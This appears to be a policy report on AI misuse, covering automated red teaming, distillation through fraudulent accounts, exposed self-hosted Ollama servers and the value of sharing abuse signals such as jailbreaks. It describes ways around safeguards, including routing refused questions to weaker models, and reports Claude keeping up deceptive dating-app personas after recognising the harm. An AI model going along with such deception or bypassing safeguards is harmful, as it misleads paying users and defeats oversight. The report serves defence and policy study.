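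Supporters expect automation to make testing affordable for small operators. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that automation cuts the work from weeks to hours. In its example, an automated assessment produced 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, and 85% of them succeeded. Operators may not need a specialised attacker. GPT-5.5, an ordinary commercial model, roughly matched human contestants when OpenAI asked it for a single attack, and did better when it could practise on the target. In a separate exercise on stealing data, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones.

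Attackers can use the same tools. The research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. At that price, almost any operator could afford to run the attack as a test, and attackers could afford it too. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that leading developers already use, so weaker developers can see what they could copy.

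The strongest red-teaming tools remain expensive and private. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as it used for the later training of its recent GPT-5 models, and it keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. Other operators benefit only through the models OpenAI trains against it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

Automation helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding flaws, but defenders must also fix them. OpenAI can use successful attacks to train its next model. A small operator that learns its downloaded model fails 85% of the time usually can't retrain it well, so it has to choose another model, add a classifier or limit what the agent can do. Automated testing is therefore most useful to small operators when the fix is easy to apply, such as requiring a person to approve every payment.

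## Observed abuse on hosted and self-hosted models

Most evidence of real attacks, as opposed to red teaming, comes from companies that host models, because they can read requests and compare accounts. Self-hosted models leave no such central record, but researchers can scan the internet for machines that answer requests from strangers, and security firms can reconstruct some attacks afterwards. Neither the hosts' reports nor the scans give the rate of abuse, because hosts count only the abuse they catch and scans count machines that somebody could abuse.

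### Campaigns that span many accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play about three quarters of the people on them. The apps advertised their service as fully human, and users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas exchanging about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

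Each conversation looked like ordinary role play. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of a legitimate companion app, and no single exchange showed that the user was paying or believed the persona was real. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including a few in which its reasoning had identified the harm. A classifier that checked these exchanges one at a time would have had little reason to block them. The deception was visible only in the wider record, which included many throwaway customer accounts, accounts held by the studio's employees, and documents describing how the apps hid features from app-store reviewers.

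Even Anthropic saw only part of the operation directly. The studio also paid real people to make video calls, and a small model from another provider suggested replies for them. A third model produced profile pictures. Research has shown that people can split misuse across providers so that no single provider sees all of it.

In another case, an account that looked like one customer belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude's classifiers allowed this because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. The account had a randomly generated email address, and Anthropic traced its operator's logins to proxies, intermediary computers that hide where a user is,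 which a group of banned accounts had also used. That connection exposed the reseller. A small host with no history of earlier bans would have had nothing to compare the logins with.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, describes a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. That user's activity alone revealed a large covert influence operation. But OpenAI found that such operations seldom stay on one platform, and that their operators may use different AI models at different stages.

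### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid the use described in its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The paper accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal work.

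The individual prompts also revealed little. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It looked suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, payment methods, timing and other technical details of the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

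By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The table gives its figures for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
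| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Distillation probably grew, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding it, and we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed to the increase.

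Moonshot's campaign shows how little each account needs to do. Anthropic says the company secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. If it spread these requests evenly over the 5,380 accounts, each account sent about six a day. If the accounts had been scattered at random over a thousand equally large hosts, each host would have seen about five of them, sending about 30 requests a day in total, and would have had very little to investigate.

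A distiller can't spread its requests across many models, because it wants answers from one in particular. This makes distillation unusually well suited to central detection. The dating-app studio could have run its personas on many different models, including one on its own servers. The remaining evidence would then have been with app stores, payment companies and the people it deceived.

Distillation also threatens Anthropic's own business, which gives the company a strong reason to investigate it. The dating apps mainly harmed people outside the company. A host that weighs only its own losses would put more effort into stopping distillers than romance scams, regardless of which does more harm to the public. Developers of open-weight models have less need to guard against distillation, since they have already released the weights.

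Bans raised the distillers' costs but did not stop them. Resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Some of the consequences affect self-hosters. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train recent versions of Qwen, a model family that many self-hosters run. Distillation can pass on a model's abilities but not the safeguards around it.

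### What company reports leave out

Hosts can report only the abuse they detect. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automatic checks or investigators identified them. A skilled attacker who avoided both would not be in the data. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that capable attackers may deliberately choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's figures probably understate what they do.

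The published cases also aren't a random sample of detected abuse, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones, which are likely to be more elaborate than usual. They show that linking accounts sometimes works, but not how often.

The threat reports also give no count of mistaken bans. Some mistakes seem likely, because the methods used to detect a campaign can implicate bystanders. People who share a proxy may be otherwise unconnected, and distillers often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies, so closing the account behind a stolen key can cut off the company it was stolen from. In biology, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned several of the scientists in its case studies for using Claude from unsupported regions, but stressed that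 it wasn't accusing them of intending harm. Ban counts therefore include people who broke an access rule but may never have misused the model.

Investigations also intrude on privacy. Anthropic examined the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded and found passwords, company documents and police data belonging to customers who did not know Anthropic was receiving them. A self-hosted model avoids that exposure, which is one reason organisations choose it.

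The reports don't state how many people worked on each case or for how long, so outsiders can't calculate what it costs to catch one campaign. This is an important gap in the evidence on economies of scale, because a large host has more data to search, but its investigators may also spend more hours on each case because the campaigns are bigger. The clearest sign of a saving is that one investigation can improve automatic checks for everyone. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover behaviour common among high-risk users.

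### What a scan of self-hosted models found

Ollama is free software for running language models on your own machine. By default it accepts requests only from that machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and Ollama has no password check of its own. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning firm Censys, searched for these open installations over 293 days. It recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

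About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, each appeared in more than 100 observations and together made up nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once. SentinelOne says the persistent hosts generated most of the activity, but the scans measured how often a host was reachable, not how much it was used. A host that wrote a million scam emails in an afternoon might therefore appear far less often than one that sat idle all year.

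More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, meaning the model could use other software to run code, open files or contact outside services. This makes an exposed host more dangerous, because a stranger's request might lead to an action as well as an answer. But the advertisement only shows that the model supports tools, so some of these hosts may have had none connected.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1%, used standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training. SentinelOne calls this a lower bound because the scans could read only prompts that the host revealed. The scans would also miss operators who didn't need such a prompt because they had trained the refusals out of the model. Even so, most of the exposure looks more like carelessness than preparation for abuse.

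Finding the person responsible is harder than finding the machine. SentinelOne couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. These percentages are only a rough guide to how many owners are untraceable, because an investigator may be able to trace an unclassified host, and a label such as "home broadband" doesn't identify the customer.

The type of network also affects who can intervene. By one classification, 56% of hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home broadband. By another, 32% were on large cloud companies' networks and another 32% on telecom or residential networks. A cloud company can disable a rented server or warn the customer who left it open, so a few large firms could protect roughly a third of the exposed hosts without running the models. SentinelOne notes that these options often don't exist for machines in people's homes.

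The hosts varied far less in software than in location. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families by every measure, and 48% of hosts used the same compressed file format. A single flaw could therefore affect many hosts, though a few shared probes could also cover a large share of them.

An abuser who finds an open host can use it for free, while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. The abuser's traffic also appears to come from the owner's address. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* mentions a confirmed case in which Pillar Security found that someone had hijacked more than 30 language models and made money from them. On hosted services, the owner of a stolen key normally receives the bill. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

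The counts of 175,108 hosts and 23,000 persistent hosts don't measure how much abuse or self-hosting there is. A bank that keeps its model behind a firewall would not appear in the scan, nor would an operator that uses other software. Careless operators are probably overrepresented in the exposed group, so its habits shouldn't be taken as typical.

### A security fix without a central operator

The fix for a flaw in Ollama had to reach thousands of independent operators. The flaw (CVE-2026-7482, or "Bleeding Llama") let anyone who could connect to an unpatched server read parts of its memory with three requests. That memory could contain access keys, the operator's instructions and other users' conversations. The server kept running normally and logged no error, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026)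 gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Ollama releases version 0.17.1, which contains the fix, without marking it as a security update |
| 28 April | Echo, an outside organisation, gives the flaw a catalogue number after the usual body, MITRE, fails to respond |
| 5 May | The security firm Cyera publishes its account of the flaw and estimates that about 300,000 servers are exposed to the internet |
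| 10 May | No attack on a specific victim has been confirmed |

The fix was available for 62 days before the flaw had a catalogue number, which many companies' security scanners rely on, and for 69 days before Cyera announced the flaw. During that time, operators had no particular reason to install version 0.17.1 sooner than any other update.

These dates show how slowly the warning spread, but not how quickly operators installed the fix. Cyera's estimate of 300,000 servers includes any that had already been updated. The earlier scan found 175,108 hosts, but the two counts came from different studies, so the difference doesn't prove that exposure grew.

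Automatic updates could let self-hosters install fixes with much of the speed of a central host. But Ollama's Windows updater didn't check that updates were genuine, so an attacker who could interfere with the update process could install malicious software that ran each time the user logged in. The security firm Striga reported the problem in January and published it on 29 April, after the usual 90 days. No fix had been published by 10 May, and NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn automatic updates off. Users who did so reduced this risk but had to find and install later fixes themselves.

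The Bleeding Llama patch was a best-shot safeguard in Varian's sense, but its benefit depended on thousands of separate decisions to install it. Delay could harm people who made none of those decisions, such as users whose conversations were in a server's memory.

### Whether bans push abusers to open models

If banned users move elsewhere, enforcement by a large host protects that host more than the public. The best-documented moves in 2026 were to other hosted accounts and models. In May, Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days. Part of the traffic went through a service whose contract prevented prompts from being stored, and the operator added software that sent biology questions to more permissive models. The operator also wrote a test to check that questions Claude would normally reject did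 not reach it.

Zhipu behaved similarly when it tried to extract Claude's cybersecurity skills. It gave up on Claude Fable, which had stronger safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. Anthropic observed that Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they considered the safeguards weaker. This is direct evidence that strict safeguards can redirect abuse, but the distillers needed strong models to copy, which gave them a reason to stay with hosted services.

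The evidence on moves to open models is less direct. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software originally designed for red teaming. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks to this software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

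Those resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so the NCSC's explanation covers both hosted and self-hosted models, but the agency did not say how much of the rise came from each. If most of the attackers used resellers, the rise would suggest weak enforcement on hosted services. If most used open models, the rise could reflect displacement, but a simpler explanation is that open models had become good and cheap enough to attract people who had never been banned from a hosted service.

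Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the NCSC named six of these attack tools and found that none exploited a new kind of weakness. The tools were exhaustive and fast, but also noisy, which helps defenders notice them. The NCSC believes established security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Potential victims can therefore reduce the harm whichever model an attacker uses, but relying on them to do so moves the cost of protection from the model's host to every organisation with a computer on the internet.

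Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told Johnson about attackers using older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only basic instructions found and exploited a weakness in 90 minutes.

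These attackers may have used DeepSeek's own service or another host's instead of running the models themselves. Neither the NCSC's explanation nor Loui's gives the share of attackers who self-hosted.

Criminals want models without restrictions. *Dark AI*, by the security company BI.ZONE, found that 22% of the posts it studied concerned uncensored language models. About 70% of the models on offer were open-source ones retrained to produce malicious material, and the rest were public models with prompts added to get around their restrictions. Some were free, while subscriptions cost from $6 to $990 a month. Since these prices are comparable to those of ordinary services, the paying customers probably wanted fewer refusals rather than a lower price. The subscriptions also give criminals their own economies of scale, because one seller can remove a model's safeguards and spread the cost over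 many buyers.

None of the popular uncensored models that BI.ZONE tested could produce a working attack tool, however. The company concluded that the models might speed up an expert's work but couldn't replace missing skills. *The agentic era arrives*, from another security vendor, Check Point, also found criminals experimenting with self-hosted models to avoid bans, but called the practice "aspirational but limited".

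Those judgements may already be out of date. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, giving attackers more options outside monitored services. The publication Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in late January 2026, performed competitively with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but was weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws. The two American models had come out only one to two months earlier.

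Attack software, like open models, is hard to withdraw once released. ThreatBook ended the open-source version of its AI hacking tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

None of this evidence tracks the same people before and after a ban, so it can't show what share of them move to open models, return under a new name or give up. A useful study would match a banned group's tools, targets and internet addresses to later attacks, and identify which model the group used in them. Hosts have the records from before the ban, while security firms and victims hold most of the evidence from afterwards.

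Displacement can still reduce harm if abusers have to use a weaker model. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for risky work on bird flu because its classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models. It judged that the older models gave mainly clerical help, far less than a stronger model would have given. Displacement to open models reduces harm in this way only while they lag behind hosted ones, and in cybersecurity the lag is now short.

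## Measurements of threat-data sharing in computer security

Hosts, security firms and victims each hold part of the evidence about an abuser. Conventional computer security has the same problem, and companies have long tried to solve it by exchanging indicators. Indicators are signs of an attack, such as an IP address, a web address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Researchers have measured how much these exchanges help, often by comparing lists that companies do not share with one another.

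### Phishing sites that the responsible company didn't know about

A phishing site imitates a bank or another trusted business to collect its customers' passwords. Banks hire specialist take-down companies to remove these sites, and in 2008 the companies estimated that removal took a few hours. In *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) investigated why the sites actually stayed up for days.

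Several take-down companies had given the two researchers their lists of phishing addresses but did not share them with one another. One company might therefore know about a site that imitated a bank while the company hired to protect that bank did not, so the second company took no action and the site stayed up. The researchers' best guess was that such sites came down only because other people complained directly to internet providers.

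Moore and Clayton summarised their results in *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them never learned of them, and two days longer on average when it learned of them after somebody else. The researchers estimated that companies' failure to share data put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

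Clayton and Moore (2008) gave preliminary figures in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"?* for how long phishing sites lasted when the business they imitated knew about them and when it did not.

| Where the site ran | Mean lifetime, business aware | Mean lifetime, business unaware | Median lifetime, business unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free web hosting | 4.3 hours | 114.7 hours | 29 hours |
| Hacked computers | 3.5 hours | 103.8 hours | 10 hours |

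The medians are far below the means, so a minority of very long-lived sites accounts for most of the extra time. Those sites still do harm. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) reports that criminals were still sending new spam for 75% of the phishing sites that had survived a week and around 60% of those that had survived a month.

In six months of preliminary figures, sharing would have reduced the money at risk by $163 million for company A's banks and by $3.5 million for company B's. About 98% of the benefit would have gone to A's clients, so B had little reason to share its list for free. A's clients were larger, and A missed a larger share of sites for larger banks.

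These dollar figures come from what the researchers call a "rough and ready" model and estimate money at risk, not actual losses. The comparison of lifetimes is observational, so the sites that the responsible company missed may have been harder to find or remove for other reasons. In that case, sharing would save less than five days. On the other hand, the $326 million estimate covers only two companies' lists, and several more companies were in the business.

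Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected that sharing would make protection worse. Fast detection requires heavy investment in technology and staff. He argued that if the strongest companies had to give their data to weaker competitors, they would move their money and staff to other products, leaving the banks with the least competent suppliers.

In reply, *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* accepts that free riding is a concern but cites research suggesting that it would not drive out all the best companies. Its proposed club would pay members who give more addresses of phishing sites than they receive. Suppose 500 sites imitate a client of company A. A finds 400 of them and company B finds the other 100. Another 500 sites imitate a client of B. B finds 300 of them and A finds the other 200. B has received 200 useful addresses and given 100, so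 it pays A a finder's fee for each of the extra 100. Each company still checks and removes the sites that imitate its own clients, which is the expensive part.

A member could avoid the fee by claiming to have found an address itself. The organiser could catch this by planting a few fake addresses in the shared list and checking whether any member claims to have found them. Contracts may be a harder obstacle. A commenter from the security company PhishLabs pointed out that take-down companies often get their data from internet providers, which forbid them to pass it on.

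Moore and Clayton argued that competitors could cooperate, because antivirus companies had exchanged samples of suspect code since the early 1990s. Olson rejected the comparison. *The Phish-Market Protocol* (2010) later proposed a secure way for competitors to share phishing data. But the companies remained unwilling to share, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, even though more than a third of the pages imitating banks were unknown to the company the bank had hired.

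### What one Google service can learn from another

A phishing address is mainly useful to the company that protects the targeted bank. Broader exchanges try to help companies in different businesses, on the theory that criminals use the same hijacked computers for several kinds of abuse. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016), Thomas, Amira and colleagues tested this theory inside Google.

Researchers collected 45 million IP addresses that six Google services had reported for abuse over two weeks in April 2015. The abuse included spam emails, spam comments, fake accounts, fake YouTube likes and malicious websites. The sixth service supplied addresses that had repeatedly failed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines. For each pair of services, they calculated how much of one service's abuse came from addresses that the other had reported on the same day.

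On average, a service could block 14% of its abuse by using the other services' data. Only 6% of the addresses attacked more than one service within a day, but these were unusually active and produced between 5% and 43% of the abuse on each service.

The 43% is the share of fake accounts that came from addresses with failed CAPTCHAs. Honest people fail CAPTCHAs too, so a failure is a weak sign of abuse. When the researchers counted only addresses that had failed more than 90% of their attempts, the share dropped to 10%.

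Blocking all the reported addresses would have shut out many innocent users, because a whole office or neighbourhood may share one address. 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic. Thomas and colleagues estimate that blocklists would have turned away 6% to 16% of legitimate new users, though they call this an upper bound because some of those users may have been undetected abusers. If an AI host with similar traffic received 10,000 honest sign-ups and 100 abusive ones, a borrowed blocklist would stop at most 43 of the abusers and might turn away 600 to 1,600 honest customers.

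The addresses also went out of date quickly. About 66% were abusive on only one day of the fortnight, partly because internet providers keep reassigning them. An average device went through 20 addresses in two weeks. Reassignment doesn't explain all of this, because 72% to 80% of the addresses that appeared to stay with the same customer were also abusive on only one day. The exceptions were those used for spam email and malicious websites, which stayed abusive for longer.

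The worst 1% of addresses produced between 48% and 82% of the abuse, depending on the service, and they generally stayed active for longer than the rest, so an exchange could achieve a lot by tracking relatively few addresses. But these addresses were also more likely than the rest to carry some legitimate traffic, which makes it risky to block them outright.

Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend that each service feed shared reports into its own classifier as one piece of evidence among others. They expect this to help new services with less developed defences, which is encouraging for small AI hosts.

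The experiment probably made sharing look easier than it is between companies. All six services belonged to Google, so nobody had to negotiate a contract or worry about helping a competitor. Each service also had its own definition of abuse, and the researchers could not check how often the reports were wrong. Outside companies would have the same difficulty with reports from Google. One social network may ban an address that registers five accounts in a short time, while another considers this normal for an address on a mobile network.

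### Feeds with little in common

Security companies and volunteers also distribute indicators in continually updated lists called feeds. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses from December 2017 to July 2018. Some were public, some came from a commercial service, and others came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of organisations share data.

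Most of the feeds overlapped little. Of the addresses listed as scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for botnets (networks of hijacked computers), malware, spam and attempts to exploit software flaws. The researchers analyzed two periods, two years apart, and got consistent results.

Many feeds also contained apparent mistakes. Of the 47 feeds, 33 listed at least one address that internet traffic could not have reached at the time, although some spam lists may include such addresses on purpose. More seriously, 21 feeds listed addresses of popular websites, so an operator that automatically blocked everything on those feeds would have cut users off from some ordinary sites.

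Expensive feeds don't overlap much either. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined data from two leading vendors through an organisation that subscribed to both. Vendors of this kind charge around $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The two vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for a group appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator appeared in both, the slower vendor listed it more than a month later on average.

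The delay estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 44 indicators. The overlap is better established, but it describes one customer's selection from two vendors' products. The vendors also use different names for the same attackers, so the researchers matched the names using an outside expert's list. Errors in that list would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

Low overlap can mean that companies have a lot to gain from pooling. It can also mean that all of them miss most of what is there, and a rough calculation shows how both can be true. In the two vendors' feeds as a whole, 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second's feed, and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. Suppose that each vendor finds indicators at random and independently of the other. The first vendor's feed is then a random sample of everything there is to find. The second vendor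 has 13.0% of that sample, so it probably has about 13.0% of everything. By the same reasoning, the first vendor has 1.3% of everything. Their combined coverage is

0.130 + 0.013 − (0.130 × 0.013) = 0.141

or about 14%. Pooling would multiply the first vendor's coverage by 11 and increase the second's by less than a tenth, which is the same kind of imbalance as between the two take-down companies. Even then, the pool would miss 86% of the indicators.

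Real vendors don't search at random. If they specialise in different regions or industries, their feeds overlap less than they would by chance, and each covers more threats than calculated. If both mainly find the attacks that are easiest to detect, each covers fewer.

Pooling may also add indicators that are no use to anyone else. If an attacker sets up a new web address for every victim, the address recorded from one attack will never match another. Mistaken entries may also appear in only one feed. A pool of such indicators could grow very large without protecting anybody.

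Overlap alone is therefore a poor measure of the value of sharing. The phishing study is more informative because it measured how long sites survived. The Google study found that the shared addresses would have caught more abuse than you would expect from their small number.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. They preferred small, carefully checked feeds because false alarms waste analysts' time, and they worried much less about missed attacks. The head of security operations at an internet provider said that one commercial source had "a negative value" because most of its alarms were false.

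A team leader at a bank put the cost of a threat-intelligence team at €1 million to €1.5 million a year, including six or seven staff and their tools. A small operator can get public feeds for free, but it still needs somebody to judge what they contain, and this labour is another fixed cost that pooling the data doesn't remove.

### Checking, passing on and acting

Volunteers can do some of the checking. In 2020, more than 4,000 people joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about attacks that exploited the pandemic. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, found that the coalition mostly collected data that the security industry already had. The coalition checked members' submissions automatically with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security vendors. This kept false alarms low, but many submissions failed the check.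 Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the domains on the coalition's blocklist were related to COVID-19.

When the coalition added domains to its blocklist, existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, the coalition's subject. A specialised pool can therefore find threats that general ones miss, although the study doesn't establish how many attacks this prevented. The coalition's quality check probably contributed to the overlap with existing systems, because a test that relies on existing vendors' verdicts tends to reject threats those vendors haven't yet detected.

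Even accurate reports help only if someone acts on them. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) examines more than 28,000 malware-spreading web addresses that the non-profit StopBadware reported to 41 hosting organisations between 2010 and 2015. The reports led to an immediate clean-up and made attackers less likely to compromise the same addresses again. But long-standing malware took much longer to clear, even after a report.

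A single batch of reports didn't reliably make hosting companies better at dealing with malware in the long term. Some improved and others got worse. All had asked for the data, so they were probably more willing to act than the average company. Someone who has left a self-hosted model open to the internet without noticing may be much less responsive.

Companies that specialise in threat intelligence often don't share it. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors. Each time somebody ran one, it contacted a web address unique to that run and created a copy of itself that carried a record of the earlier runs. The researchers could therefore follow each program, and the addresses it contacted, from one company to the next.

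| Step | Vendors out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Analysed the program | 20 |
| Shared what they found | 5 |
| Contributed to the suspension of a web address | 2 |

The first analysis almost always happened within half an hour, but sharing often took hours or days. One antivirus company appeared to wait about two days before passing programs to a central vendor. After it did, many more companies ran them, and in two of three experiments the web address was eventually suspended. Such delays lengthened the time before anyone blocked or suspended an address by up to 20%. Galloway and colleagues note that a vendor can benefit from delay because its own feed is exclusive in the meantime.

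The antivirus companies free ride, as theory predicts. In their presentation of the study, Galloway and colleagues report that five of nine antivirus companies took data from shared platforms and only one contributed. Most of the redistribution depended on four vendors that sharing had made central, so a failure or policy change at one of them could affect many companies that had never dealt with it directly.

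Vendors that copy from one another also don't provide independent opinions. If ten of them call a file malicious, all ten may be relying on one company's analysis. An operator that requires several vendors to agree before blocking something may therefore get less protection from mistakes than it expects.

The researchers could detect sharing only when a recipient ran a program or looked up its address, so they would have missed data that companies received and left unused. The 30 vendors accepted free submissions from the public, and vendors that work only with paying customers may behave differently.

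### What makes an indicator worth sharing

Sharing phishing addresses works well in these studies mainly because of the nature of phishing sites, and less because of the size of the pool. A phishing site often stays at the same address for days and attacks many people, so a warning can arrive in time to help. The recipient can open the page and see that it imitates a bank, without trusting the sender. Removing the page seldom harms innocent people. The company with the contract has a reason and the means to act.

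An IP address is a poorer indicator in nearly every way. It may belong to somebody else by the next day, innocent people may be using it at the same time, and the address itself doesn't prove that the report was right. It is still useful as one piece of evidence, especially if it is among the small group of addresses responsible for most of the abuse.

Indicators are also easier to pool when they have a standard form. An IP address can go straight into a filter, but someone has to interpret a description of how a group operates. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026), a study of two decades of public threat reports, had to use a language model to extract the attackers, victims and indicators from 13,308 documents because reporting standards were inconsistent.

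### Whether AI abuse signals qualify

These studies all concern conventional attacks, so applying them to AI takes some inference. The table roughly assesses five things that AI hosts could share.

| Signal | Useful to other operators | How soon it expires | Risk to innocent users | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address behind an account | Sometimes | Often within a day | High | Hardly |
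| Payment card or email address | If the abuser uses it again | When the abuser replaces it | Moderate, since some are stolen | Hardly |
| Text of a harmful prompt | Rarely word for word | Quickly as an exact match, slowly as a training example | Depends on the setting | Yes, by reading it |
| Jailbreak | Often, especially with weaker models | When the model changes | Low | Yes, by trying it |
| Scam site or malware made with AI | Yes, for security companies and victims | Often within days | Low | Yes |

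An account name at one host doesn't identify the user at another, so hosts have to share the details behind the account. These details sometimes recur, as the reseller and distillation cases showed, but abusers can also open new accounts or use stolen access keys. A shared blocklist would therefore miss many abusers and block some of their victims, much as in the Google study.

The recipient would also have to trust the sender's judgement. A list of card numbers or email addresses would leave out the wider record that exposed the dating-app studio. Hosts may ban people for reasons that other hosts don't have. If Anthropic shared its bans on scientists in unsupported regions without giving the reason, other hosts might treat those scientists as dangerous.

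Account details would probably help small public hosts most at sign-up, when they know nothing about a new customer. A bank that runs a model only for its own staff would gain very little. The details also wouldn't help against an abuser who self-hosts, because that person doesn't need an account.

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so a list of exact prompts would soon be out of date. The repetitive prompts used for distillation are a partial exception. Examples of them are useful to other developers of leading models, but not to a hobbyist whose model nobody wants to copy.

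Prompts stay useful longer as labelled examples for training classifiers. Wu and Wei's results suggest that pooling these examples helps most with disguised requests. The lesson from the COVID-19 coalition is that if the pool accepts only prompts that classifiers already flag, it will leave out the examples that would improve the classifiers most.

Privacy adds to the cost of sharing prompts, because they can contain passwords and company documents that someone would have to remove first. A phishing address contains little that needs removing. A customer's contract may also forbid the host from sharing prompts at all, as internet providers' contracts did with some of the phishing data.

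**Jailbreaks.** Jailbreaks resemble phishing addresses more than any other signal from inside an AI service does. Many work on more than one model, especially those that have worked on a robust one. Recipients can test a jailbreak on their own model within minutes. Ordinary users are unlikely to write one by accident. Jailbreaks also stay relevant longer for a self-hoster that keeps its old weights.

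A jailbreak is also a working attack, which makes it more dangerous to share than most indicators. A thief gains little from a list of other criminals' phishing sites, but anyone who gets into a pool of shared jailbreaks can use them against operators that haven't yet responded. Members that respond slowly are therefore a bigger problem when sharing jailbreaks than in the vendor study.

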